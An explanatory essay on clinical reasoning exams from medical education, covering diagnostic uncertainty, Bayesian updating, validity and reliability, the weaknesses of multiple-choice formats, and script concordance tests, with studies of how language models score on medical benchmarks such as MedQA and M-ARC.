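# Using clinical reasoning exams from medical education to test how language models reason under uncertainty

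## Clinical reasoning, uncertainty and what makes an exam valid

Clinical reasoning is how a clinician gathers information about a patient, weighs possible explanations and decides what to do. Medical schools and licensing bodies must judge whether the people they pass can do this, and over several decades they have built exams for it that go beyond multiple choice. In a script concordance test, the examinee judges how a new finding changes a given diagnostic hypothesis. A key-feature problem tests only the steps of a case that are critical or where mistakes are most likely. In an objective structured clinical examination, or OSCE, examinees rotate through timed stations and at many of them question a simulated patient, usually a person trained to play the same patient for everyone.

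In recent years researchers have also given some of these exams, or tests modelled on them, to language models. A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict what comes next, and it answers a question by generating text piece by piece. Researchers usually compare models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Exams from medical education are attractive for this purpose because people have already spent decades working out what the scores mean. But that work concerned human examinees, and judging how much of it could apply to a model requires a few ideas about diagnosis and testing.

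### From first complaint to decision

Suppose a 58-year-old woman comes to a clinic after three days of breathlessness. Before she has finished describing it, the clinician probably has a few explanations in mind, such as pneumonia, heart failure and a blood clot in the lung. These hypotheses come from illness scripts, the organised knowledge of diseases that clinicians hold in memory. The list of conditions that could explain the problem, usually ranked by likelihood, is called a differential diagnosis. The clinician uses it to choose questions, asking about a swollen calf or a recent long flight because a clot is on the list. *Developing and Validating a Coding Scheme for Clinical Reasoning in History Taking* (2026) describes this pattern in patient interviews generally.

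The clinician then interprets each answer. A swollen calf makes the clot more likely and pneumonia relatively less likely, and the revised list suggests the next question or test. *Improving Diagnosis in Health Care* (2015), a report from the National Academies, which advise the US government, describes diagnosis as a loop like this, in which even the patient's response to treatment provides new information. The aim is to reduce uncertainty enough to make a good decision, not to eliminate it. Frost (2026), in *Navigating Medicine’s Uncertainties*, writes that how far to reduce it depends on the danger of the treatment, the danger of leaving the condition untreated, and the risk involved in finding out more. A clinician might reasonably start a cheap, safe antibiotic at a probability of pneumonia that would never justify opening someone's chest.

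*The challenge of cognitive science for medical diagnosis* points out that choosing what information to collect is part of clinical reasoning, and that non-clinicians, who tend to think only of interpreting it, may not recognise this. Premature closure is a common error in collecting information, in which the clinician settles on a diagnosis before gathering enough to rule out the alternatives. Many exams present the patient as a vignette, a short written description that already includes the relevant findings, so much of the gathering has been done for the examinee.

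Researchers have not agreed on one meaning for the term either. Gordon, Rencic and colleagues (2022), in *Advancing the assessment of clinical reasoning across the health professions*, cite a count of 110 different terms for clinical reasoning, some as broad as "competence". The meaning of "judgment" also varies. Some surgical researchers measured it by the force a trainee applied to tissue, while in other fields it means sound decision-making. Gordon and colleagues recommend that exam designers state whether they treat reasoning as a process or as an outcome. Marking only the final diagnosis treats it as an outcome, while observing which questions the examinee asks the patient treats it as a process. These approaches can give different results, since a clinician may guess the diagnosis correctly after a poor interview.

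### Three things called uncertainty

"Uncertainty" is even less clearly defined. *Defining and Measuring Diagnostic Uncertainty in Medicine* (Bhise, Rajan and colleagues, 2017) reviewed 123 articles on diagnostic uncertainty and found that none defined it. People use the term for at least three things, which don't always occur together.

One source of uncertainty is evidence that does not settle the diagnosis. The breathless woman's findings may fit both a clot and pneumonia. Frost separates uncertainty that more knowledge could remove (is the pathologist's report correct?) from uncertainty due to chance (will this heavy smoker develop lung cancer?). The line between the two can shift as knowledge grows. A severe reaction to the gout drug allopurinol looked random until researchers linked it to a gene variant that raises the risk nearly a hundredfold.

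Competent clinicians also disagree with one another. In *Diagnostic interobserver variability of atypia assessment in columnar cell lesions*, 13 expert breast pathologists judged whether ten digital slides showed abnormal-looking cells. Overall agreement was 64.1%. The experts split seven to six on two slides and were unanimous on two others. The organisers had picked difficult cases, so such experts differ less often in ordinary work. After two meetings to discuss the slides, a smaller group voted again and became unanimous on two more, but on one slide a majority of ten to three for abnormal cells became a majority of six to three against. An expert majority on a hard case is therefore evidence about the right answer, but it can change after discussion.

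Disagreement among physicians may be a poor measure of how unsettled the evidence is. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analyzes a benchmark in which physicians judged whether a language model's answer to a health question met a written criterion. The physicians disagreed on 22.5% of 29,511 such cases. The odds of disagreement were about 2.5 times as high when the question lacked context or was ambiguously phrased as when there was no uncertainty, but they were no higher when the medicine itself was ambiguous. The effect of missing context was small, explaining only about 3% of the variation, and most of the disagreement had no identifiable source. These physicians were grading answers, usually two to a case, so the result may not transfer to diagnosis.

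The third thing is a person's or a model's confidence in its own answer. Bhise and colleagues define diagnostic uncertainty in these terms, as the clinician's own sense of being unable to explain the patient's problem accurately. Confidence is useful to others only if it is well calibrated, meaning that it matches how often the answers are right. For example, about 70% of the diagnoses given with 70% confidence should be correct.

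Physicians' confidence is often a poor guide to their accuracy. According to Medical Xpress' *Docs' confidence in diagnosis unrelated to diagnostic accuracy* (2013), Ashley Meyer and colleagues had 118 physicians diagnose four vignettes, two easier and two harder, and rate their confidence. Accuracy was much lower on the harder pair, but mean confidence fell only from 7.2 to 6.4 out of 10. Among the internal medicine residents in *The relationship between time to diagnose and diagnostic accuracy*, average confidence accounted for about 3% of the differences in average accuracy. The residents had some sense of when they were struggling, since they rated the cases they got wrong as more complex. But they wanted to look something up in 68% of those cases and 59% of the cases they got right, a difference that could be due to chance.

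Disagreement among experts, uncertainty in the evidence and calibration are different things. If ten clinicians read the same vignette and each thinks a clot is 60% likely, they agree completely, even though the evidence is far from decisive. Their confidence is well calibrated if about six in ten such patients have clots. An exam that rewards agreement with those clinicians would not measure the examinee's calibration.

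### How far a finding should move a hypothesis

When a finding does not settle a diagnosis, Bayes' rule gives exactly how much it should count. The rule calculates the probability of a hypothesis after the finding from its probability before and the strength of the finding as evidence. The usual measure of strength in medicine is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more common the finding is among patients who have the disease than among patients who do not. If a sign appears in half of the patients with a disease and a tenth of the patients without the disease, its likelihood ratio is 5.

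The arithmetic is easiest in odds. A probability of 20% is odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25. The rule is then

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

so a finding with a likelihood ratio of 5 turns 0.25 into 1.25. To get back to a probability, divide the odds by one plus the odds: 1.25 / 2.25 is about 56%. Counting patients gives the same answer. Of 100 patients, 20 have the disease and 10 of those show the sign; 80 do not have it and 8 of those show the sign anyway. Ten of the 18 patients with the sign have the disease.

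| Probability before | Odds before | Odds after (× 5) | Probability after | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.01 | 0.05 | about 5% | 4 |
| 20% | 0.25 | 1.25 | about 56% | 36 |
| 80% | 4 | 20 | about 95% | 15 |

The evidence is equally strong in every row, but the shifts in probability differ greatly. Two clinicians who agree on what a sign is worth can therefore report different shifts because they started from different probabilities. An examiner who asks how much a finding changes a hypothesis needs to decide whether the question is about the strength of the evidence or the size of the shift.

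Ignoring how likely a disease was before testing causes harm. The National Academies describe clinicians who interpreted a false positive HIV screening test in a low-risk patient as infection. Even a test result with a likelihood ratio of 1,000 would raise a probability of one in 10,000 to only about 9%.

Bayes' rule is hard to apply at the bedside. The starting probability is often a guess. Multiplying the likelihood ratios for several findings is valid only if the findings are independent among patients with the disease and among those without it, and some findings, such as fever and a raised white cell count, tend to occur together. The rule also does not describe how clinicians think. The article *Clinical Reasoning* divides research on the subject into work that describes what physicians do and work that sets up an optimal model and measures how far physicians depart from it. Bayes'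 rule belongs to the second kind. A clinician can reach the Bayesian answer by recognising a familiar pattern, without being aware of calculating anything.

### Validity as an argument about scores

Specialists in testing no longer call an exam itself valid, though the usage remains common. The standard reference, *The Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, published by the American Educational Research Association and two partner organisations, attaches validity to the interpretation of a score for a particular use. Validity evidence is whatever supports that interpretation and use. *Validation of educational assessments* (Cook and Hatala, 2016) compares the interpretation to a hypothesis, which evidence can support or undermine but never finally prove.

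Cook and Hatala use the blood test for prostate-specific antigen to show that the case for using a test depends on its purpose. The test is highly reliable and strongly associated with prostate cancer, but doctors no longer widely recommend it for screening healthy men, because it is often high when there is no cancer and leads to needless biopsies. It remains useful for monitoring patients already treated for prostate cancer.

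Gordon and colleagues point out that showing an exam identifies students who are ready to pass a paediatrics placement would not justify using it to license paediatricians. In their phrase, validity evidence does not "travel" with the test. Calling an exam "validated" means only that someone has collected evidence about its validity, and that evidence may have been unfavourable.

The *Standards* sort the evidence into five sources.

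| Source of evidence | What it concerns | Example from a clinical reasoning exam |
|---|---|---|
| Content | Whether the questions represent the ability | Clinicians check that the chest pain cases include the common and the dangerous causes. |
| Response process | Whether examinees and markers do what the designers assumed | Students think aloud as they answer, and researchers see whether they weigh the findings or spot a giveaway word. |
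| Internal structure | How the questions relate to one another and to the ability | Students who do well on half of the cases tend to do well on the other half. |
| Relations to other variables | Whether scores go with other measures as theory predicts | Experienced physicians outscore final-year students. |
| Consequences | What the exam and the decisions based on it lead to | Students who fail and get extra training go on to treat patients better. |

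Some sources of validity evidence are more informative than others. Experienced physicians differ from students in many ways, so a gap between their scores would also appear on a test of factual recall. A lot of evidence from one source does not make up for having none from another. Gordon and colleagues found that few papers on clinical reasoning exams used an explicit validity framework or offered validity evidence.

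A list of sources gives little help in deciding which evidence matters most, so Cook and Hatala use a scheme by the measurement theorist Kane. It sets out the assumptions that connect an exam performance to the decision based on it. The examiner assumes that the score captures the performance, that performance on these cases represents performance on similar cases, that exam performance reflects performance with real patients, and that all this is a sound basis for the decision. The argument is only as strong as its weakest assumption, so that is the one to test.

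### Reliability and what can go wrong with a score

Reliability is how far scores would stay the same if the test were repeated with other items, raters or occasions. It is part of internal structure, so it is only one piece of validity evidence and cannot replace the rest. For example, a bathroom scale that always reads five kilos too heavy is reliable but inaccurate.

The figure that exam studies report most often is Cronbach's alpha, which estimates reliability from a single sitting by looking at how consistently the items rank people:

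alpha = k / (k − 1) × (1 − sum of the item variances / variance of the total score)

Here k is the number of items, and variance measures how spread out the examinees' scores are. If the items are uncorrelated, the variance of the total equals the sum of the item variances and alpha is zero. If strong examinees do well on most items and weak ones do badly, the totals spread out much further and alpha approaches 1. Alpha also rises with the number of items. With equally variable items and an average correlation of 0.2 between them, ten items give an alpha of about 0.71 and forty give about 0.91. Clinical exams need many cases because success on one case poorly predicts success on another, a finding known as case specificity.

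Alpha is calculated from one sitting, so it cannot show whether the same person would score alike next week. If one examiner marks a whole OSCE station, it cannot show whether a colleague would have marked it the same way. Alpha also depends on who sat the exam, because reliability is the share of the variance in scores that reflects real differences between examinees. If real ability has a standard deviation of 10 points and measurement error has one of 5, reliability is 100 / (100 + 25), or 0.8. For a group whose ability has a standard deviation of only 5 points, the same exam with the same error has a reliability of 0.5. Cook and Hatala note that similar learners typically produce lower values.

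Even a reliable score can mislead in two general ways. The exam may test too little of the ability, which specialists call construct underrepresentation. If every case is a vignette that supplies all the findings, the exam doesn't test information gathering, however well it tests interpretation, and a clinician prone to premature closure can pass it. Scores may also vary for reasons irrelevant to the ability, which is called construct-irrelevant variance. For example, long, dense vignettes partly measure reading speed and command of the language. A subtler source of this variance is response style, a habit of using a rating scale in a certain way whatever the question. Someone who favours the ends of a five-point scale will score differently from someone who keeps to the middle, even if they know the same medicine.

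## Why multiple-choice exams fell short, for students and for models

A multiple-choice question sets a problem, often as a vignette, and asks for the best of four or five options. In the early 1950s the National Board of Medical Examiners, whose certificate many American states accepted in place of their own licensing exams, replaced essay papers with multiple-choice questions because different markers graded the same essay differently. A machine marks every answer sheet the same way. Critics then questioned the format's validity, saying that it tests too little of clinical reasoning and partly rewards skill at taking exams.

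### Objections to the format

The most familiar objection to multiple-choice exams is cueing, where the options help the examinee find the answer. A student who would never have thought of a blood clot in the lung may recognise it in a list or reach it by eliminating the other options. Researchers measure cueing by setting the same question with and without options. *Use of very short answer questions compared to multiple choice questions* counts positive cueing whenever a student gets the multiple-choice version right and the open version wrong. This happened on about a fifth of the questions among students who answered the open version first. Among those who answered the multiple-choice version first, it happened on 4% in one group and 8% in another, presumably because they remembered the options. Some of the apparent cueing is lucky guessing. A student who cannot answer 40% of the questions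 and guesses randomly among five options will, on average, get 8% of the whole exam right by luck. *Assessment of higher order cognitive skills in undergraduate education* cites an overall advantage of 11 points for multiple-choice over open questions.

A second objection is that examinees don't have to gather the findings themselves, and they get hints from the vignette about which ones matter. If a vignette about breathlessness mentions a long flight, a practised examinee knows the flight is there for a reason. Examinees also don't have to decide whether they have enough information, because the question would otherwise have no answer.

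Multiple-choice questions also need a single correct answer. When experts split as evenly as the breast pathologists did on some slides, an examiner cannot fairly mark either answer as the correct one. Exam committees tend to drop questions on which their experts disagree, so an examinee can score very well without seeing a case on which good clinicians differ.

Finally, knowing what to do is different from doing it. George Miller, an American medical educator, gave this objection its standard form in 1990 with a four-level pyramid. From bottom to top, the examinee "knows" the facts, "knows how" to apply them, "shows how" in front of an examiner, and "does" it in ordinary practice. Multiple-choice exams test the two lower levels. A student may know that she should ask about a swollen calf and still forget to ask when a frightened patient is talking quickly.

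### Patient management problems

The first large attempt at a better exam addressed the objection about vignettes. *Assessment in the context of problem-based learning* traces it to the 1960s, when McGuire and Babbott, among others, developed paper simulations called patient management problems. The examinee read the patient's opening complaint, chose a next step from a list, such as ordering a chest X-ray, and uncovered the result, in some versions by rubbing away an opaque coating. The result led to further choices, and eventually to a diagnosis and a treatment. Each action carried a score, and examiners took the total as a measure of clinical reasoning.

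The scores were hard to defend because experts given the same problem took different routes through it and assigned different credit to each decision, so the examiners had no agreed scoring key. Scoring a sequence of actions instead of a single answer had made the disagreement among experts worse.

The usual scoring also rewarded a habit of asking for everything, which is irrelevant to the ability being tested. When every useful action earned credit, a student who worked down the whole list collected most of the points, while an experienced doctor who recognised the illness from three findings and stopped there, knowing enough to act, scored lower.

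The most damaging discovery was that an examinee's scores on different problems correlated at only about 0.1 to 0.2, a pattern called case specificity. *Assessment in the context of problem-based learning* concludes that no general skill of clinical reasoning, independent of knowledge, could be measured, although researchers had expected to find one that applied to any case.

Case specificity makes long problems very inefficient. For k equally variable cases with an average correlation r between them, the formula for alpha reduces to

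alpha = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

If scores on different cases have an average correlation of 0.2, an exam needs 16 cases to reach a reliability of 0.8. If the correlation is 0.1, it needs 36. At 20 minutes per case, the exam lasts between five and twelve hours. Adding detail to each case does not help much, because the problem is having too few cases.

In 1986 the Medical Council of Canada, which runs the national qualifying exam for doctors, set out to replace its patient management problems, long branching cases on paper. If a candidate's success varies from case to case, an exam should contain many short cases. The council's project led to key-feature problems, which keep only the critical steps of each case. Few later exam designers went back to the long format.

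### What multiple choice does well

Multiple choice outlasted the format meant to improve on it. In *Very short answer questions vs. multiple choice questions in health professions education*, Sher, Arshad and colleagues (2026) still describe it as the most widely used written format in the field and credit its efficiency and reliability. By the formula above, even if any two questions correlate at only 0.05, less than patient management problems did, a 76-question exam reaches a reliability of 0.8. At a minute per question, it takes 76 minutes. It also covers 76 topics, so a student cannot pass just because she has seen three of them on the ward, as she might if the exam had only three cases.

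Defenders also argue that multiple-choice questions can test more than recall. "Which drug dissolves blood clots?" tests only recall. But suppose a question asks how to treat the breathless woman from the previous section, who has a clot in the lung and falling blood pressure and had brain surgery a week ago. A clot-dissolving drug could cause a fatal bleed in her brain, so the examinee has to weigh that risk against the danger of the clot. According to *Knowledge maps*, the evidence does not support the belief that open-ended questions test higher-order thinking better than well-written multiple-choice ones. "Well-written" matters here, because *Assessment of higher order cognitive skills in undergraduate education* acknowledges that most multiple-choice questions test only factual recall. It attributes this to poor writing and finds the same fault in open-ended exams.

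Defenders of multiple-choice exams argue that cueing does little harm if it raises everybody's marks, because examiners can raise the pass mark. *An experimental comparison of multiple-choice and short-answer questions on a high-stakes test* cites a review by Schuwirth and van der Vleuten, who acknowledged cueing but concluded that the response format has less effect on what an exam measures than people suppose. It also cites Sam and colleagues, who disagree, arguing that students who practise on past papers learn to use cues to exclude wrong options, which raises their marks without making them better at diagnosing patients.

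This dispute depends on whether cueing helps all examinees by about the same amount. If the students who can pick the right answer are mostly the ones who could have produced it themselves, cueing does little to change their ranking. That may well be true of students, who have taken similar courses and have limited time to memorise past papers, but it is less obviously true of a language model, which may have been trained on the past papers, the textbooks and the websites that discuss both.

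### Near the ceiling on licensing questions

MedQA, the most widely used benchmark in this area, has a test set of 1,273 four-option questions in the style of the US licensing exam. Freyer, Glauert and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking decision models against generative large language models on medical multiple-choice questions*, ran 15 configurations of text-generating models on all of them in October 2026. The best, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, scored 96.86%, getting 40 questions wrong. The usual figure for human experts is 87%. In 2022 the best model score was around 60%, which is about the passing mark for people.

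Licensing exams elsewhere give similar results. In *Textbook-level medical knowledge in large language models*, four models from 2025 scored between 95.6% and 97.2% on 793 questions from the Japanese national exam. Some question sets are harder. In *From Small to Large* (Nananukul and Kejriwal, 2026), the best of 14 models scored 83.8% on MedMCQA, which comes from Indian entrance exams for postgraduate training, compared with the 90% credited to experts.

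*Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (2026) describes MedQA as near its ceiling and no longer able to separate one leading model from another. The true ceiling may also be below 100%, because some of the answer keys are doubtful. Of the 3,076 questions in four benchmarks, Nananukul and Kejriwal examined the 107 that all 12 models in their main comparison got wrong. On 94 of these, at least eight models chose the same "wrong" answer. One question asks whether a particular disability score is adequate on its own for measuring stroke patients' outcomes. The key is yes, and all 12 models answered no. A newer model used to audit the keys judged 65 of the 107 to be wrong, outdated or ambiguous. No clinician ruled on the disputed keys, and models trained on much the same text can share a mistake. Still, critics of relying on a single key would expect this pattern, and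 it means that a half-point difference between two leading models may be due to a few bad questions.

### Removing the options

A model could score highly by working through the case, by recognising the answer among the options, or by having seen the question in training. Nananukul and Kejriwal tried to separate these explanations. They gave the 12 models the same 2,576 questions without the options, and used another model to judge whether each free-text answer matched the key. Mean accuracy fell from 82.3% to 50.9%. Every model lost at least 24 percentage points, and the two that Google had adapted to medicine lost the most, at 40.0 and 37.6 points.

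The models' 31-point fall is far larger than the 11 points reported for students, but it overstates the effect of cueing by an unknown amount. Some of the questions make no sense without their options. One from MedMCQA reads, in full, "In mandibular primary second molar the true statement is", which even a dentist could not answer. Other open questions have several defensible answers, but the answer key accepts only one.

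The differences between models are more informative, since unanswerable questions should lower every model's score. With the answer options, developers' larger models outscored their smaller ones by an average of 10.1 points. Without the options, the average gap grew to 13.4 points, and it widened for all six developers. The ranking of the models also changed. Cueing therefore did not raise all models' scores equally, so the defence of multiple-choice exams that works for students is weaker for models.

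To test for memorisation, Nananukul and Kejriwal showed each model only a question's four options and asked it to write the question. The best models produced a matching question about a quarter of the time. The models also did better on the questions they could reconstruct, answering 88.4% correctly compared with 81.0% of the rest. But distinctive options make a question easier to reconstruct and possibly easier to answer, so the gap does not prove that the models had memorised those questions. The high accuracy on the rest suggests that memorised questions account for only a small part of the scores, though a question that a model cannot reconstruct may still have been in its training data.

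### Replacing the right answer

Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tested whether models work out the answers to multiple-choice questions or recognise them. They sampled 100 MedQA questions and replaced the correct option in each, such as "Reassurance", with "None of the other answers". After a clinician checked that the new option was correct, 68 questions remained. Six models answered both versions, with instructions to reason step by step. The researchers argued that a model that works out the answer from the case should be equally accurate on both versions, because the medicine has not changed.

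| Model | Correct, original (of 68) | Correct, modified (of 68) | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 63 | 57 | 8.8 |
| o3-mini | 65 | 54 | 16.2 |
| GPT-4o | 60 | 42 | 26.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 63 | 40 | 33.8 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 58 | 33 | 36.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 55 | 29 | 38.2 |

The article numbers three of the models differently in its text and its table. The text and PsyPost's *Top AI models fail spectacularly when faced with slightly altered medical questions* give the same drops for GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

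The argument has a gap, because the modified version can lower an examinee's score even when her reasoning is sound. In the original version she only needs to see that one option is best, but in the modified version she has to be sure that each of the other three is wrong, and the second-best option can look acceptable once the best one is gone. If she correctly rejects each wrong option 95% of the time, she rejects all three only 86% of the time. Bedi and colleagues did not give the questions to any people, so nobody knows how far doctors' scores would have fallen.

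That explanation could account for DeepSeek-R1's drop of about nine points, but it is much less plausible for the four models that lost more than 25. DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini are reasoning models, which developers train to write out many intermediate steps before answering. Those two lost the least, which suggests that reliance on recognising the answer was already declining in early 2025, when the tests took place. The estimates are rough because there were only 68 questions, and the confidence interval for DeepSeek-R1's drop runs from about 3 to 19 points.

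### Familiar patterns that mislead

The medical abstraction and reasoning corpus (M-ARC) tests for a different weakness, what psychologists call the Einstellung effect, where a familiar solution comes to mind and blocks a better one. *Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning* (Kim, Podlasek and colleagues, 2025) presents the corpus's 100 new multiple-choice questions. In one, a patient who takes blood thinners has become less alert. That combination normally suggests bleeding in the brain and calls for an urgent scan. But this patient was born without a brain, so a brain bleed is impossible, and the right choice is to get more information.

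In other questions, a test result falls just past the usual threshold for treatment, but another fact makes the threshold irrelevant. About half of the 100 questions include the option of seeking more information, so the examinee has to judge whether the vignette contains enough to act on, which ordinary multiple-choice questions never require. The medicine is basic, and a question was included only if at least two of three physicians thought a medical graduate could reasonably answer it.

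Five physicians averaged 66% on the test. The best models available at the end of 2024 scored lower, with DeepSeek-R1 at 52%, DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 1.5 Pro at 50%, and OpenAI's o1 at 48%. Several models scored below the roughly 20% expected from guessing. In a question about rechecking a doubtful blood pressure, o1 recommended measuring it on the forehead with a special cuff that does not exist. The models were also poorly calibrated. Kim and colleagues asked a model each question 15 times, changing the patient's age by a few days, and used agreement among the answers to measure confidence. The models often repeated the same wrong answer.

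Newer models have closed the gap. *Advances in LLM Reasoning Enable Flexibility in Clinical Problem-Solving* (Shidara, Prem and colleagues, 2026), by largely the same team, tested reasoning models released in 2025 on the questions. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 averaged 75%. The scores of GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 Fast did not differ significantly from the physicians'. On the 20 questions that most of the physicians got wrong, Claude Opus 4.1 was consistently right on 11 and consistently wrong on five. Calibration had also generally improved.

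The physician average comes from only five people and could plausibly lie anywhere between 55% and 75%. The questions are also public, so later models may have seen them in training. Neither team has shown that the questions measure inflexibility rather than, say, careless reading, as both acknowledge. Still, the simplest interpretation of the two results is that the weakness was real in 2024 and that training models to reason at length removed most of it on questions like these.

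A larger benchmark, *MedEinst* by Chen, Huang and colleagues, suggests that some of it remains. It contains 5,383 pairs of cases covering 49 diseases. One case in each pair is ordinary. The other changes the evidence that distinguishes two diagnoses, so the correct answer flips while the rest of the case still resembles the original. Even leading models often got the altered case wrong when they had diagnosed the ordinary one correctly. In some errors, the model never mentioned the decisive finding. In others, it mentioned the finding but still chose the likelier disease. GPT-5 also made a more elaborate error, inventing a mechanism to explain why the contradictory finding fitted the wrong diagnosis.

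The contrast may arise because M-ARC's contradictions are easier to catch. A patient without a brain cannot have a brain haemorrhage, so a model that checks its reasoning step by step will notice the contradiction. In *MedEinst*, the altered finding changes which of two diseases fits better, and a model can notice it and still give it too little weight. GPT-5 dates from 2025, and the leading models of late 2026 may do better.

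### From exam scores to clinical work

Miller's objection that knowing is not doing is harder to test on a model, because few studies observe models doing clinical work. As the nearest substitute, Kim and Yoon (2025), in *Questioning Our Questions*, collected 702 evaluations of 85 models from 168 published studies of clinical tasks. They compared how the models ranked on each task with how they ranked on a benchmark, using Spearman's correlation, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and 0 when they are unrelated. MedQA predicted clinical performance better than any other benchmark, with a correlation of 0.59. Benchmarks predicted one another much better, and MedQA's average correlation with the other medical benchmarks was 0.81.

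The correlation was 0.59 overall but varied widely by task. It was 0.80 for choosing treatments and 0.70 for diagnosis, but 0.52 for answering patients' questions, 0.48 for overall management and 0.28 for extracting information from clinical text. Licensing examiners assume that a person who knows the medicine can also read a patient's notes, but they have to check this in a model.

However, two-thirds of the evaluations that Kim and Yoon counted as "clinical performance" were themselves multiple-choice, and many used board exam questions or quizzes. MedQA's correlation was 0.76 with tasks from board exams and 0.54 with tasks from clinical vignettes, so the 0.59 correlation probably overstates how well MedQA would predict work with patients. Other features of the data could have raised or lowered that figure. Kim and Yoon had to estimate about 42% of the medical benchmark scores statistically,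 and the average task compared only 3.6 models. With three models, Spearman's correlation can only be 1, 0.5, −0.5 or −1.

The collection also predates reasoning models and ranges from weak early systems to GPT-4o. Correlations, like reliability, shrink when the members of a group are more alike, so the ranking probably predicts much less among models that all score above 94% on MedQA.

In a later study, researchers at Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in Boston, tested 21 models on cases revealed in stages. They reported in 2026 that all the models reached the correct final diagnosis more than 90% of the time when they had all the relevant information, but did consistently worse at the earlier steps. According to the website Peter Attia MD, the cases were 29 vignettes from the MSD Manual, a medical reference work, and accuracy on the differential diagnosis was around 75%. When an answer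 counted only if it was complete, every model failed on more than 80% of the differentials.

The 80% failure rate on differentials sounds worse than it is. A final diagnosis is one item, but a differential is a list that fails if any condition is missing. If a full list has six conditions and a model names each of them 75% of the time, independently, it produces the complete list only 18% of the time. The study had no clinicians for comparison, and doctors' own lists would often be incomplete by the same rule. The gap between 75% on differentials and more than 90% on final diagnoses is better evidence of a weakness, though one task may be harder than the other for anyone. The gap appears when the findings do not yet single out one disease, and a multiple-choice vignette usually starts after that point.

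## Script concordance tests: items, panels and scores

A script concordance test starts earlier in the diagnostic process than most multiple-choice questions, when a patient's findings still fit several conditions. The examinee reads a short vignette, a hypothesis and one new fact, then marks on a five-point scale how much more or less likely the fact makes the hypothesis. Examiners give the same questions to a reference panel of experienced clinicians, and an examinee's credit depends on how many panel members chose the same answer rather than on an official correct answer. Bernard Charlin of the University of Montreal and his colleagues introduced the format in the late 1990s.

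### Illness scripts

The name comes from script theory in cognitive psychology. In the 1970s Roger Schank and Robert Abelson proposed that people make sense of familiar situations by drawing on organised knowledge of what usually happens in them. Someone in a restaurant expects a menu, a meal and a bill, and notices if the bill comes first. An illness script similarly links what a clinician knows about a disease's causes, features and management. Students begin to form illness scripts with their first patients and refine them with experience.

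*Script concordance testing* (Lubarsky, Dory and colleagues, 2013), a guide for teachers from the Association for Medical Education in Europe, illustrates the theory with a case of headache. A young woman tells her doctor that the left side of her head is very painful. The doctor thinks of migraine almost immediately and expects nausea and sensitivity to light. If the patient has both, migraine becomes more likely. If she has a fever and a stiff neck, the doctor also thinks of meningitis, and from then on compares each finding with both scripts.

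On this account, clinicians interpret findings by judging whether each one supports the hypothesis, counts against it or makes no difference. Two students may know the same facts about migraine, but only one may have linked them well enough to see what a stiff neck means for that diagnosis. The test's designers inferred that examinees with better-developed scripts would agree more often with experienced clinicians, and "concordance" refers to this agreement. This inference needs checking, because an examinee might agree with the panel for other reasons.

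### One item, step by step

The writer of an item starts with a patient seen recently in ordinary practice. In Lubarsky and colleagues' example, a 58-year-old woman comes to the emergency department after two weeks of intermittent vertigo, a false sense of spinning, and feels well between episodes. The vignette is deliberately too short to settle the diagnosis. The writer then lists the explanations a clinician would consider, along with some findings that would help to choose between them and some that would not. Pairing explanations with findings gives three questions, and the examinee answers each one by completing the phrase "this diagnosis becomes" with a mark from −2 to +2:

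| If you were thinking of | And then you find |
|---|---|
| Benign paroxysmal positional vertigo | Each episode goes on for 30 minutes |
| Transient ischemic attacks | She has a history of hypertension |
| Ménière's disease | A surgeon recently removed a skin lesion |

Benign paroxysmal positional vertigo is an inner-ear disorder in which head movements trigger spells of spinning. The spells usually last less than a minute, so 30-minute episodes count against it. In a transient ischemic attack, part of the brain briefly loses its blood supply. High blood pressure makes these attacks more common, but many 58-year-olds have high blood pressure and no attacks, so the finding is weak support. Ménière's disease, another inner-ear disorder, is unrelated to skin lesions.

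For questions about diagnosis, Lubarsky and colleagues label the points of the scale "ruled out or almost ruled out" (−2), "less likely" (−1), "neither more nor less likely" (0), "more likely" (+1) and "certain or almost certain" (+2). They include "almost" because examinees avoid the ends of a scale if the wording is absolute. Other questions are about a test or a treatment. In one, examinees judge whether a history of stomach ulcers makes it more or less appropriate to replace a patient's aspirin with the drug clopidogrel, on a scale from "contraindicated" to "indicated".

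The labels for diagnosis mix changes in probability ("more likely") with final probabilities ("certain or almost certain"). In the earlier example, a finding with a likelihood ratio of 5 raises a likely diagnosis to about 95% but a rare one only to about 5%, so an examinee could reasonably mark +2 for the first but not the second. *Script Concordance Tests* (Fournier, Demeester and Charlin, 2008) labels +2 "very likely", which is also a final probability, while other versions use "much more likely", which describes a change. The vignette does not give a starting probability, so examinees who agree about a finding may still mark different points.

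An answer of 0 is a definite judgement that the finding has no effect on the hypothesis, whereas the middle of an opinion poll scale often means "don't know". For the question about the skin lesion, 0 is the obvious answer. Fournier and colleagues say novices find 0 hard to assert, because it takes experience to be sure that a fact doesn't matter. They tell writers to spread the panel's likely answers across the whole scale, since students soon notice if most answers are +1 or −1. A test with too many neutral answers is also easy to game, as *Examining the effects of gaming and guessing on script concordance test scores* showed by calculating the score an examinee would get by answering 0 throughout.

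Each question in a case stands alone. An examinee who reaches the question about hypertension should ignore the 30-minute episodes and go back to the vignette. *Summative assessment of 5th year medical students' clinical reasoning* (Duggan and Charlin, 2012), which describes the format's first use as a compulsory exam at the University of Adelaide, gives the example of a 74-year-old woman who has a sore leg and becomes breathless five days after gallbladder surgery. One question adds a chest X-ray showing areas of collapsed lung, and another adds an oxygen level of 96%, which the examinee should consider without the X-ray.

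If examinees carried findings over from one question to the next, one misreading could lose them marks on every later question in the case. Examinees tend to do this when consecutive questions concern the same hypothesis, so Fournier and colleagues advise writers to change the hypothesis with each question. This makes scores cleaner but the task less realistic, because findings accumulate in real cases.

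Lubarsky and colleagues recommend about 25 cases with three questions each, which takes 60 to 90 minutes. They recommend this many cases because of case specificity. One question per case would sample even more widely, but examinees find it exhausting to take in a new patient for every question.

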